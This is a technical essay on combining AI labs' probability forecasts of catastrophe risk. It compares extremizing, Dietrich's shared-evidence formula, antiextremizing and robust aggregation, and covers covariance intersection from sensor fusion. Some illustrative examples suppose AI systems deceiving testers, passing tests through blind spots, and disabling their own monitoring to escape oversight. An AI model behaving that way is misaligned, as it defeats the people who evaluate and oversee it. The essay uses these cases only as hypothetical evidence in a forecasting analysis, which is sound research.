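A model that treats evidence as either shared by every lab or private to one leaves out evidence shared by only some of them. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) uses a more general version of the model, with a separate signal for every subset of the experts. Five labs have 31 such subsets, including ten pairs and ten trios. Evidence that passes between two labs through a joint project or a departing employee would belong to one of the pairs.

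The overlap between each pair of labs doesn't determine how much the labs know together. For example, five labs could have δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. If every piece of evidence belongs either to all five labs or to just one, the labs jointly hold the entire pool, and anyone who read all their files would know the outcome for certain. If every piece that any lab holds belongs to exactly four of them, they jointly hold only 62.5% of the pool. The best estimate from the reports is 3.2% in both cases, and in the second case reading all the files wouldn't change it.

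### Why δ matters as much as overlap

In the two rows with δ = 0.1, the correction depends strongly on how much each lab knows. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 1.73, and the estimate falls to 1.3%. (The factor happens to equal √3, but it applies on the probit scale, where it has a stronger effect.) With no overlap, the factor is 6.7, and the estimate falls to about four in a billion billion.

That last figure is absurd as a risk estimate, and it depends on reports that are very unlikely under the model. A lab that uses only a tenth of the pool should almost always report close to 50%. It would report 10% or less only about once in 17,000 times, and five labs with entirely separate evidence would practically never all do so. If the reports pool to 10%, then either δ is larger than 0.1 or the base rate is not 50%.

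The spread of the reports doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. Five labs with δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 would typically differ by about as much as five labs with δ = 0.1 and λ = 0, but the formula gives 7.2% in the first case and almost zero in the second.

### Estimating δ and λ from the reports

Satopää and colleagues estimate both numbers from a single set of reports by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that would make the observed reports most probable. The method treats reports far from 50% as a sign that the forecasters know a lot, and similar reports as a sign that they know the same things.

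In a comment on *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Neyman says he strongly suspects that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts vary less, because the experts probably have more information in common. He does not present this as a result, and hopes to find a formal rule that takes the variance into account.

The table below applies the maximum likelihood method to three sets of five reports, each with an average probit corresponding to about 10%.

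| Reports | Estimated δ | Estimated λ | Probit factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 9.5%, 10%, 10.5%, 11% | 0.62 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 9.9% |
| 5%, 7%, 10%, 14%, 18% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 8.3% |
| 3%, 6%, 10%, 16%, 25% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 5.7% |

As Neyman suggests, less spread leads to less extremizing. Even the widest set of reports gets a probit factor of 1.24, which is equivalent to a log-odds factor of about 1.28, well below √3.

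These estimates are very imprecise, because five reports are too few to measure spread well. For the middle set, a 90% confidence interval for the spread allows corrected estimates from 1.4% to 9.3%, even if we take the average as given. The estimate of δ is even less reliable, since it depends almost entirely on how far one average lies from 50%. Five labs that all report 1% would have an estimated δ of 0.84, which implies they had seen most of the evidence, but they might only be repeating a low base rate.

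### The trial with 44 top forecasters

Satopää and colleagues tried their method on 44 superforecasters from the second year of the Good Judgment Project. The forecasters predicted 123 events, 23 of which happened, with an average of about 24 forecasts per event. The researchers estimated δ and λ separately for each event, using only its forecasts and no past outcomes.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
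| Average probability | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Average probit | 0.128 |
| Gaussian model | 0.123 |

The model did best, scoring about 4% better than the probit average. About three fifths of the gain came from better calibration and the rest from separating likely events from unlikely ones more clearly. It did this despite using a base rate of 50% when only 19% of the events happened.

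This is a small gain from a small trial. A difference of 0.005 over 123 events adds up to about 0.6 points, and a single badly missed event can worsen the total by up to 1 point. The trial also left out every method that has to be fitted to past outcomes, including the usual rule with a fitted factor. It therefore shows that the model can beat plain averaging, but not that estimating the overlap beats applying the same modest factor to every question. Satopää and colleagues present the trial as a simple demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

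### Noise and herding

The model assumes that forecasts differ only because forecasters use different evidence. Real forecasters also make random errors and influence each other, and both can distort an estimate of overlap based on the spread of their forecasts.

Suppose five labs use exactly the same evidence, which supports a 10% risk, but four of them misjudge it a little. The five reports are 3%, 6%, 10%, 16% and 25%. The right pooled estimate is still 10%, but the formula gives 5.7% because it treats the disagreement as private evidence. It gives an extremizing factor above 1 whenever the reports differ at all, even if error causes all the differences.

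Now suppose the same five reports do reflect private evidence, so that 5.7% is correct, but before publishing, each lab hears the others' numbers and moves nine tenths of the way towards the average. This herding hides the private evidence by narrowing the published reports to a range of about 9% to 11%, so the formula leaves the estimate at about 10%. For risks below 50%, herding makes the corrected estimate too high, while noise makes it too low.

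Stock analysts' forecasts show how little agreement can reveal about the quality of the evidence. *Experts' earning forecasts* finds that analysts' typical error in predicting company earnings was about ten times their typical disagreement for companies in the S&P index, and about seven times for European companies. The paper attributes this to herding, arguing that independent analysts should have disagreed more when the information was so ambiguous. But under the Gaussian model, analysts who all used the same weak evidence would also agree closely and be badly wrong, without copying anyone. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) likewise warns that forecasters who use the same data, or consult each other before their first reports, may agree even when the evidence is poor. If five labs all report about 10%, the regulator has little reason to extremize their average or to trust it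 more than any one lab's report.

Satopää's later method, described in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, allows for noise. It treats disagreement as noise when the forecasts differ by more than private evidence could explain. On four years of tournament forecasts, its Brier score was about 20% better than that of a simple average, almost entirely because of better calibration. However, with one forecast from each person, it can only estimate the minimum amount of noise, because smaller disagreements could come from either noise or private evidence.

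This limitation matters most for small groups and for groups that share information. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues tested the method on randomly chosen groups from the tournament. With only five forecasters, it improved accuracy about as much as the plain probit average did. In groups of ten who were almost all teammates, it did worse than the probit average. They explain that teammates' disagreements were almost all noise, but the method still treated part of them as private evidence.

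For forecasts made several weeks ahead, the method gained more by correcting bias than by combining separate evidence. Individual forecasts were too close to 50%, and moving the average away from 50% happened to correct this. The researchers think that forecasters are unlikely to have much separate evidence until an event is close and more news appears.

### Using many questions to measure overlap

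Overlap is easier to estimate when the same forecasters answer many questions, because the forecasts of two people who use the same evidence should rise and fall together from one question to the next. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to estimate a separate δ for each forecaster and a separate overlap for each pair. It also restricts the estimates to keep small errors from growing large in the pooled forecast.

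They applied it to the 100 most active forecasters in the project's second year. For forecasts made 30 to 60 days before a question was due to resolve, the average δ was 0.80 for superforecasters, 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone. In an example with five forecasters, the model estimated a relatively high overlap between the two superforecasters from the same team. The researchers had not given the model team membership data, so this is some evidence that it can detect real overlap.

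The gains were smaller when the question was further from being resolved. Compared with averaging log-odds, the model reduced the typical error (the square root of the Brier score) by about 21% at 30 to 60 days, 17% at 60 to 90 days, and only 2% at 90 to 120 days. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the earlier forecasts were less well calibrated, that there was less data for estimating the overlap, and that forecasters as a group had little useful information that far ahead.

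Labs estimating the risk of a catastrophe may have to wait years to learn the outcome. A regulator could ask them a series of related questions, such as how a new system will perform on tests that nobody has run yet, and use their answers to estimate how much their evidence overlaps. But labs might share most of their evidence about test performance and little of their evidence about catastrophic failures, or the reverse. The estimate would apply to the catastrophe question only if the labs draw on similar evidence for both.

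## Which point the estimate should be moved away from

The Gaussian model assumes a base rate of 50%, so it never raises a pooled estimate that is below 50%. With a different base rate, the same reports can call for a correction in the opposite direction. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2008) describes a group whose members each give a hypothesis a probability of 70%, based on different evidence. If they all started at 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and the group should go above 70%. If they all started at 90%, each has found evidence against it, and the group should go below 70%. If they all started at 70%, their evidence hasn't changed their estimates, and the group should stay at 70%.

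Extremizing away from 50% ignores the probability people held before they saw their evidence. If two people both report 50%, the rule leaves their pooled estimate at 50%, whatever the extremizing factor. Dietrich's formula puts the group at 90% if both started at 10%, because each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by nine, and at 10% if both started at 90%.

### Counting shared evidence once

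The labs have read the same papers and know about the same public incidents, so the right starting point for their private evidence is the shared-evidence estimate. This is the probability they would give if they knew only the base rate and the shared evidence. Let S be the log-odds of that estimate and Lᵢ the log-odds that lab i reports.

Lab i's private evidence moves its estimate from S to Lᵢ. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the catastrophe will happen, divided by how probable it is if it won't. Lᵢ − S is therefore the logarithm of lab i's likelihood ratio. A regulator can calculate this logarithm from the two estimates without seeing the evidence.

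Now assume that the labs' private evidence is independent given the outcome and the shared evidence. The likelihood ratio for all the private evidence together is then the product of the separate ratios, so their logarithms add up:

pooled log-odds = S + (L₁ − S) + … + (Lₙ − S).

Each report already contains S, so adding n reports counts the shared evidence n times. The formula subtracts (n−1)S so that the evidence is counted once. In *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (2004), Dietrich describes the prior information as coming in n times and being "taken out" n−1 times.

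The formula is an extremizing rule that moves the average log-odds away from S by a factor equal to the number of labs. The table below shows how many times different rules count each kind of evidence when there are three labs. The base rate is part of S, so each rule counts it as many times as it counts the shared evidence.

| Rule for three labs | Shared evidence counts | Each lab's private evidence counts |
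|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | 1 time | ⅓ of a time |
| Average log-odds, extremized from 50% by 2.5 | 2.5 times | 0.83 times |
| Sum of log-odds | 3 times | 1 time |
| Shared-evidence formula | 1 time | 1 time |

Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that an average of forecasts represents shared evidence correctly, although people sometimes criticise averages for double counting it. Extremizing the average away from the wrong point does double count that evidence.

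### Three labs at 8%

Suppose three labs each report a risk of 8%, or −2.44 in log-odds. Their average is also 8%.

If the shared evidence alone supports 5% (S = −2.94), each lab's private evidence raised its log-odds by 0.50. Perhaps each has caught its own system deceiving testers and has not disclosed it. Adding all three increases to S gives −1.44, or 19%. This is far above any lab's report, because no lab knows what the other two have found.

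If the shared evidence supports 8%, the labs' private evidence has not changed their estimates, and the pooled estimate stays at 8%. If the shared evidence supports 15% (S = −1.73), each lab's private evidence lowered its log-odds by 0.71, and the pooled log-odds fall to −3.86, a probability of 2%.

Extremizing from 50% by a factor of 2.5 gives 0.2% in all three cases. This is about 1/9 of the right answer if the shared evidence supports 15%, and about 1/86 if it supports 5%.

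| Shared-evidence estimate | Right pooled estimate for three labs at 8% | Factor from 50% that would give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.59 |
| 8% | 8% | 1 |
| 15% | 2% | 1.58 |
| 35% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.07% | 3 |

If the labs' reports stay fixed at 8%, more alarming shared evidence lowers the pooled risk. When the papers they have all read support 15% and each lab still reports 8%, each lab's private evidence must be reassuring. Combining the three separate sets of private evidence brings the pooled estimate below 8%.

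Choosing a factor to apply from 50% means assuming how much risk the shared evidence supports, as the last column shows. When three labs each estimate 8%, a factor of 1.5 is right if the shared evidence supports about 14%, √3 if it supports 18%, and 2.5 if it supports 35%. Any factor above 1 implies that the labs' private evidence has, on balance, lowered their estimates. That may be true, but a regulator should have some reason to believe it before extremizing a low risk estimate from 50%.

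The formula is very sensitive to S. With three labs, any error in S shifts the pooled log-odds by twice as much in the opposite direction. If all three labs are at 8% and the regulator can't tell whether the shared evidence supports 4% or 6%, the pooled estimate could be 27% or 14%. With five labs at 8%, an error in S shifts the log-odds by four times as much, and the same uncertainty gives 62% or 23%. The regulator could ask the labs for their shared-evidence estimates, but small errors in their answers would still shift the pooled estimate a lot.

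### Double counting in the other direction

Moving the estimate away from the base rate avoids assuming a starting point of 50%, and it scored best on Metaculus questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. However, if the forecasters share evidence that the base rate leaves out, this method double counts that evidence.

Suppose the base rate is 1%, published research has raised every lab's estimate to 8%, and no lab has any relevant private evidence. The right pooled estimate is 8%. A regulator who treats the reports as independent would use the base rate in place of S and count each report as separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 8.6. Three reports would multiply the odds by 638 and raise the estimate to about 87%. Extremizing from 1% by a factor of √3 would still give 30%.

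An out-of-date estimate of the shared evidence can cause the same error. Suppose the labs agree in January that the shared evidence supports 8%, and a paper published in March doubles each lab's odds. In June they each report 15%. If nobody has updated S, the formula treats the paper as three private discoveries and gives 41%, when the right answer is 15%.

### When to average and when to multiply

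Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, reach similar conclusions by asking how a pooled estimate should respond to new evidence. They recommend different methods depending on whether people's information is shared or private.

If everyone has the same information, Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question means averaging log-odds. If everyone agrees on a probability, the group adopts it, which makes sense because nobody knows anything the others don't. Geometric pooling also satisfies external Bayesianity, the requirement that when new evidence reaches everyone, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. If a published paper leads three labs to each double their odds, averaging their log-odds doubles the pooled odds, whereas adding their log-odds would multiply the pooled odds by eight.

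Dietrich and List favour multiplicative pooling when people share a fixed common background and all their other information is private. This method multiplies the individual probabilities, divides n−1 times by the common starting probability, where n is the number of people, and rescales the results so they add to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same as the shared-evidence formula.

Dietrich and List argue for multiplying on the grounds that private evidence should affect the group's estimate just as much whether one member learns it before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative rules meet this requirement. If one of three labs finds a result that doubles the odds, multiplying doubles the pooled odds, while averaging log-odds raises them by only 26%.

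They also suggest that multiplying the probabilities without dividing by a starting probability is plausible when the individuals share no background information. For three labs, this is the same as extremizing from 50% by a factor of 3. Rival labs that read the same papers clearly do share background information.

### When the independence assumption fails

The shared-evidence formula assumes that the labs' private evidence is independent given the outcome and the shared evidence. That is, if we knew the shared evidence and whether the catastrophe would happen, learning one lab's private findings would not help us predict another's. Keeping the findings secret does not make them independent in this sense.

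Labs that use the same evaluation methods can all make the same mistake. Suppose the shared evidence supports 15%, and three labs privately run the same set of tests on a system. A safe system always passes, while a dangerous one passes only if the tests have a blind spot for its kind of danger, which has a probability of 49%. Each lab sees a pass and lowers its estimate to 8%. The formula gives 2%, but the right answer is 8%, because all three labs' tests have the same blind spots.

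Evidence shared by only some of the labs also breaks the assumption. Dietrich proves that people who share such evidence have positively correlated findings, even once we know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the evidence common to all three labs supports 5% and each lab reports 8%, but two of them raised their estimates because of the same joint experiment. The labs then have only two separate pieces of evidence beyond what they all share, so the pooled estimate should be 13% instead of the 19% that three separate pieces would support.

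Dietrich's solution is to ask for an estimate from each subgroup as well, based only on what all its members know. For three labs, let S₁₂ be the log-odds that labs 1 and 2 would give on the evidence they have in common, and let S₁₂₃ be the log-odds for all three. If the separate pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, his method reduces to

pooled log-odds = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ − S₁₂ − S₁₃ − S₂₃ + S₁₂₃.

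This needs up to seven estimates for three labs and 31 for five. The members of each subgroup would have to work out together what they all know, which rival labs might refuse to do. Dietrich's alternative is for each subgroup to tell everyone else what it knows, so that this knowledge becomes shared evidence. If the two labs gave the third the results of their joint experiment, the shared-evidence estimate would rise to 8%, the third lab would raise its own estimate to 13%, and the formula would correctly give 13%.

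The labs may also disagree about what the shared evidence supports. Dietrich's more general formula measures how far each lab has moved from its own shared-evidence estimate, then adds all the movements to a compromise starting point. He and List suggest averaging the labs' starting log-odds, since everyone has the same information at that stage. Suppose three labs now estimate 8%, but their shared-evidence estimates were 2%, 5% and 15%. Private evidence has raised the first two labs' estimates and lowered the third's, and the pooled estimate is 17%.

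All these formulas assume that the labs report what they believe. Suppose the three labs have no private evidence and the shared evidence supports 5%, but they hedge when answering the main question and report 8%. If they give 5% as their shared-evidence estimate, the formula treats each lab's hedging as private evidence of higher risk and gives 19%. If they hedge by the same amount on that estimate too, the formula gives 8%, which is much closer to the correct 5%.

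### Antiextremizing

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) argues that extremizing should mean moving the average forecast away from the base rate, whether or not that takes it further from 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. Antiextremizing means moving the average towards the base rate or past it.

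If extremizing means moving an estimate away from the base rate, and the base rate of a catastrophe is 1%, then raising the three labs' pooled estimate from 8% to 19% is extremizing and lowering it to 2% is antiextremizing. The usual definition measures from 50%, which reverses the two labels.

Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that pooled forecasts need extremizing because they count the base rate repeatedly. Each expert's forecast includes the base rate, but the pooled forecast should count it only once. If all the evidence is private, removing the extra copies usually makes the pooled forecast more extreme. If the experts share evidence, they have seen less in total, so the correction is smaller and can even make the forecast less extreme.

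In one of their examples, two experts estimate the probability that the next loan will default. At first, every default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the base rate is 50%. Each expert then sees how two loans turned out. Someone who has seen d defaults among m loans should give a probability of (d+1)/(m+2), so an expert who has seen two defaults reports 75%, and an expert who has seen one reports 50%. The table gives the right pooled estimate for different amounts of shared evidence.

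| | Both report 75% | One reports 75%, the other 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two reports | 75% | 62.5% |
| Right answer if they saw no loans in common | 83% | 67% |
| Right answer if they saw one loan in common | 80% | 60% |
| Right answer if they saw the same two loans | 75% | Cannot happen |

When both experts report 75%, the correction shrinks from eight percentage points to five if they share one loan, and to zero if they share both. When one reports 75% and the other 50%, sharing one loan reverses the direction of the correction. The first expert saw two defaults, so the shared loan must have defaulted. That was the only default the second expert saw, so the second expert's other loan must have been repaid. Together they have seen two defaults among three loans, which supports 60%. The average of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

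The shared-evidence formula also gives 60% in this case. The default that both experts saw supports an estimate of 67%. One expert's private loan raised that to 75%, and the other's lowered it to 50%. But if both experts report 75%, the formula gives 82% instead of the correct 80%. It slightly overstates the private evidence because the loans, like the flips of Neyman's coin of unknown bias, are independent only given the underlying rate.

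Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a flexible rule of this kind to several public data sets, and it antiextremized the average forecast in 18% to 73% of cases. Antiextremizing was much more common when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, which the researchers call bracketing.

These figures are a weak guide to how often the labs' estimates would need antiextremizing. In the earlier version of the paper, three machine-learning models predicted defaults on about a million loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars, and the rule antiextremized about a fifth of the forecasts in each data set. But the models had access to the same data about each loan or car, so they differed more in how they used the evidence than in what evidence they had. The rule also did only slightly better than a fitted log-odds rule that left out the base rate. Its log loss was 0.2327 for the loans and 0.2925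 for the cars, compared with 0.2329 and 0.2928 for the log-odds rule and 0.2347 and 0.2966 for the plain averages. And the researchers could fit their rule to known outcomes, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

Some of the antiextremizing may also come from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and two labs with no shared evidence report 2% and 10%. Their average probability is 6%, but the right answer is 4.1%, which is below the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues would count this as antiextremizing. Averaging the log-odds gives 4.5%, which is already below the base rate, and the formula moves it further down to 4.1%.

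Bracketing doesn't reliably indicate when to antiextremize the labs' pooled estimate. If the base rate is 1%, the shared evidence supports 15% and all three labs report 8%, the reports don't bracket the base rate because they are all above it. But the right pooled estimate is 2%, most of the way back to the base rate.

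## What can be guaranteed when the overlap is unknown

A regulator may not know how much the labs' evidence overlaps, what estimate the shared evidence alone would support, or even the base rate. It could then look for a pooling rule that does tolerably well however the evidence is arranged, an approach called robust aggregation. The popular extremizing factor of √3 comes from this approach, but the theorem behind it requires a known base rate. The rules that work without one extremize very little or not at all.

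### Pooling as a game

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) treats pooling as a game. The aggregator chooses a rule for combining the experts' reports into one forecast. An adversary then chooses the information structure (who knows what, and how it relates to the outcome) that makes the rule perform worst. The experts are honest and calibrated, but the aggregator sees only their reports.

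The score is the rule's regret, which is its expected squared error minus that of someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows the information structure. Regret equals the average squared gap between the two forecasts. If the rule gives 10% when the full evidence supports 30%, the squared gap is 0.04. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, explain that the rule's own error would be a poor criterion because the adversary could leave every expert uninformed, which would make all rules look equally bad.

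With no limits on the adversary, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25. Always answering 50% guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, since its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. In the proof by Arieli and colleagues, two experts each see one toss of a separate fair coin, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each toss alone is uninformative, so both experts always report 50%, but anyone who saw both tosses would know the outcome.

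The same construction works at lower risks. Suppose two labs each hold a random digit from 0 to 9, and a catastrophe follows if the digits add up to 0 or 10. Each lab reports 10% whatever its digit, although the two digits together determine the outcome. A regulator who knew that the base rate was 10% could guarantee a regret of 0.09 by always answering 10%, and the labs' reports would not help it do better.

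A record of each lab's past forecasts would not solve this problem. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that the limit stays at 0.25 even if the aggregator knows how often each expert gives each forecast. The regulator has to know something about how the labs' evidence is related.

### What assumptions buy

The table shows what can be guaranteed from two experts' reports under different assumptions. The first three rows assume the experts' evidence bears directly on the outcome.

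| Assumption about the two experts | Lowest regret that any rule can guarantee | A rule that achieves it or comes close |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | Always answer 50% |
| One knows everything the other knows, and more | 0.0225 | Average the probabilities, giving more weight to the one nearer 0% or 100% |
| Their evidence is independent given the outcome | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | Average the log-odds and multiply by 1.03 |
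| Their evidence is independent given a hidden condition that sets the risk | 0.0234 to 0.0255 | Average the log-odds and multiply by 1.17 |

When one expert knows strictly more than the other, the right answer is the better-informed expert's report, but the aggregator doesn't know which report that is. A plain average of the probabilities can have a regret of 0.0625. This happens when one expert knows nothing and reports 50% while the other knows the outcome, so the average is off by 25 percentage points. Following the more extreme report is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714. The best rule weights each report x by 1/(x(1−x)), or by the square root of this if the reports are more than 40 points apart. For example, it combines reports of 1% and 20% into 2.1%. The result always lies between the two reports, so the rule never extremizes beyond both.

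Even when two labs have independent evidence, the right amount of extremizing depends on the base rate. If both labs report 10% and the base rate is 50%, the right factor is 2, which gives 1.2%. With a base rate of 1%, the same reports support 55%. An aggregator who doesn't know the base rate has to guard against errors in both directions. Arieli and colleagues propose using the average of the two reports as a guess at the base rate, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260. When the labs agree, this rule leaves their estimate unchanged.

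Chen and colleagues' rule does slightly better. It multiplies each expert's log-odds by 0.5168 and adds the results, which is the same as extremizing the average log-odds by a factor of 1.03. Two reports of 10% become 9.4%. So even if the regulator knew that the labs' evidence was independent, it would have almost no reason to extremize without knowing the base rate.

In the hidden-condition version, the experts learn about something that affects the probability of the event but doesn't determine whether it happens. This fits the labs better, because their tests might reveal whether a system is dangerous, but even a dangerous system might never cause a catastrophe. The best factor rises to 1.17, which turns 10% into 7.1%.

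These are weak guarantees for rare events. A regret of 0.0226 corresponds to a typical gap of 15 percentage points from the right answer. In the mirror image of the worst case that Chen and colleagues found for the 1.03 rule, one lab has no evidence and reports the base rate of 19%, while the other has found something alarming and reports 80%. The right answer is 80%, but the rule gives 49%. And if the regulator knows that the base rate is 1%, it can guarantee a regret below 0.01 by ignoring the labs altogether, although it would then miss any warning of a catastrophe in their reports.

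More experts don't necessarily help. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the base rate is unknown, the lowest regret anyone can guarantee rises back towards 0.25 as the number of independent, equally informed experts grows. In an example adapted from theirs, three quarters of a large group report 25% and the rest report 75%. If the base rate is 50%, the event almost certainly won't happen, but if it is 30%, the event almost certainly will. Their bound is uninformative for groups smaller than about a thousand, but the base rate already matters a lot with four labs. Three reports of 25% and one of 75% support a risk of 10% if the base rate is 50%, and 59% if it is 30%.

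### Where the factor of √3 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* usually measures a rule by its approximation ratio instead of its regret. All the experts' evidence together would reduce the error of someone who knows only the base rate by some amount, and the approximation ratio is the fraction of that reduction that the rule achieves. If the possible reduction is 0.005, a rule that achieves none of it has a small regret but an approximation ratio of zero. This makes the ratio more demanding than regret when the event is rare.

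They also limit the adversary to information structures that satisfy projective substitutes, which roughly means that evidence has diminishing returns. For any two groups of experts, one group's prediction of what the other believes must not get worse on average when everyone in both groups learns what some further expert knows. Two labs with the same test result satisfy this condition, but the two experts with the coin tosses don't. Before either toss is public, each expert can predict the other's belief perfectly, because it is always 50%. Once one toss is public, the expert who saw the other toss knows the outcome, and the rest can't predict what that expert believes.

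Neyman and Roughgarden show that it isn't enough to use a simpler condition, which only requires each extra expert's evidence to reduce the error by less when more is already known. Suppose someone splits a secret among the experts so that a certain number of them can reconstruct it together, while any smaller group learns nothing. If that number is random, the simpler condition holds on average, but no pooling rule can guarantee a better result than trusting an expert picked at random.

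Their rule averages the experts' estimates and moves the average away from the known base rate, which they call the prior:

pooled estimate = prior + d × (average − prior).

For k experts, the factor is d = k(√(3k²−3k+1) − 2)/(k²−k−1). The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees.

| Experts | Factor d | Trust one expert at random | Average | Average, then extremize by d |
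|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The theorem's recommended factor is 1.42 to 1.53 for a pool of three to five labs, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

The gain from extremizing also depends on knowing the prior. When the prior is unknown, no rule can guarantee more than 36% for five experts, and the plain average already guarantees 34%.

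### Whether the theorem covers the labs

The extremizing factor is a compromise between very different ways the experts' evidence might overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate this with experts whose evidence is either identical or entirely independent. For five experts with independent evidence, extremizing by a factor of 1.53 achieves 52% of the possible improvement, compared with 36% for averaging. If the five have identical evidence, extremizing achieves 72%, compared with 100% for averaging.

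A regulator with some idea of the overlap doesn't need to hedge this widely. For real-valued estimates that add up independent pieces of evidence, the right factor is the Gaussian model's γ, the equivalent number of labs that share no evidence. With five labs, 1.53 is exactly right if any two of them share 57% of what each uses. Above about 74% overlap, which rival labs could easily exceed, the plain average is more accurate than the extremized one. The threshold is almost the same for two or three labs.

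The theorem covers estimates of real-valued quantities, such as next year's economic growth. A probability technically qualifies because it is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But we then have to apply the rule to the probabilities themselves, and the result can fall below 0%. If five labs average 10%, the rule gives 15% when the prior is 1%, but −11% when the prior is 50%.

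Applying the factor to log-odds avoids impossible answers, but the theorem doesn't cover this step, and Sevilla says in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* that he is arguing for it independently. The proof uses squared distance from the true value, and an event that happens has infinite log-odds, so the proof can't simply carry over. The choice of scale also changes the result. With the same five reports and a prior of 1%, working in log-odds gives 28% instead of 15%. With a prior of 50%, it gives 3.4%. Sevilla's good results on Metaculus questions are evidence that the method works there, but they don't extend the guarantee to log-odds.

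Neyman told Sevilla that it wasn't clear what a prior means for pooled log-odds, and that the approximation ratio might be the wrong thing to optimize. He suggested Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from using the wrong probability. It differs greatly from squared error for small risks. If the right answer is 10%, estimates of 0.1% and 20% are about equally bad by squared error, but the divergence is ten times larger for 0.1%. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) also found in experiments that the ratio was not a good criterion for pooling forecasts.

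Complementary evidence is a more basic problem. Suppose one lab discovers that a system could disable its own monitoring with a certain stolen password, and another discovers that similar systems can obtain such passwords. Neither discovery is very alarming alone, but together they show how a system could escape oversight. The second discovery is worth more to someone who knows about the first, so evidence no longer has diminishing returns and the theorem doesn't apply. Sevilla thinks diminishing returns are plausible for forecasts in general but acknowledges that they aren't guaranteed. The assumption seems harder to defend for AI catastrophes, which may well require several failures at once.

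If the regulator does know the shared-evidence estimate, it can use that estimate as the prior, as long as the labs' remaining evidence has diminishing returns. Suppose the shared evidence supports 5% and five labs all report 8%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.53 multiplies the log-odds gap between 5% and 8% by 1.53, which gives 10%. Counting each lab's remaining evidence in full would give 39%, which is right only if none of that evidence overlaps.

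### The cautious rule in sensor fusion

Engineers who combine estimates from several sensors face the same problem. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example of two estimates of one quantity, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the variance to 0.5. If one estimate is a copy of the other, the variance is still 1, and a robot that assumes 0.5 is overconfident.

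The standard cautious method is covariance intersection. For a single quantity with error variances A and B, it sets the combined variance C by

1/C = (1−ω)/A + ω/B,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. It combines the estimates themselves using the same weights. In the example above, C is 1 for any ω, so the method claims no gain from having two sensors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the method is safe whatever the true correlation. More precisely, the reported variance is never smaller than the actual one, provided that this was true of the original estimates. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck (2017), in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, cite proofs that no linear rule can guarantee a smaller variance if the correlation is completely unknown.

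Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, describe covariance intersection as a special case of log-linear pooling, another name for the geometric pooling that Dietrich and List favour when everyone has the same information. For a yes-or-no event, if lab i has weight wᵢ and the weights sum to one, then

pooled log-odds = w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ = S + w₁(L₁ − S) + … + wₙ(Lₙ − S).

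The rule counts the shared evidence once, even when S is unknown, but it counts each lab's private evidence only in proportion to the lab's weight. With equal weights, the engineers' rule is the plain average of log-odds, which has an extremizing factor of 1 and so does not extremize.

Guo and Kong report a similar result for forecasts. Suppose the experts are equally accurate and each sees one of two possible signals, but nobody knows how their signals are correlated. If forecasts are scored by absolute error, simple averaging is the best rule in the worst case. If k of the experts may be lying, the best rule is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest, as long as the liars are a small enough share. Under squared error, the best rule is less simple and stays closer to 50%.

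A method that is cautious in the engineers' sense can still understate risk. Covariance intersection keeps a robot's position estimate from being treated as more precise than it is, but a pooled probability has no separate variance to which that guarantee could apply. Averaging the probabilities avoids double counting, but the result can still be much too low, as it was for the three labs at 8% whose combined evidence justified 19%.

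Noack and colleagues try to make the method less wasteful by estimating the most information two estimates could share and subtracting only that. This can help when the estimates have several dimensions, such as a position on a map, because two sensors that are precise in different directions can't have all their information in common. It doesn't help with a single number, because the less precise estimate could be based entirely on shared data.

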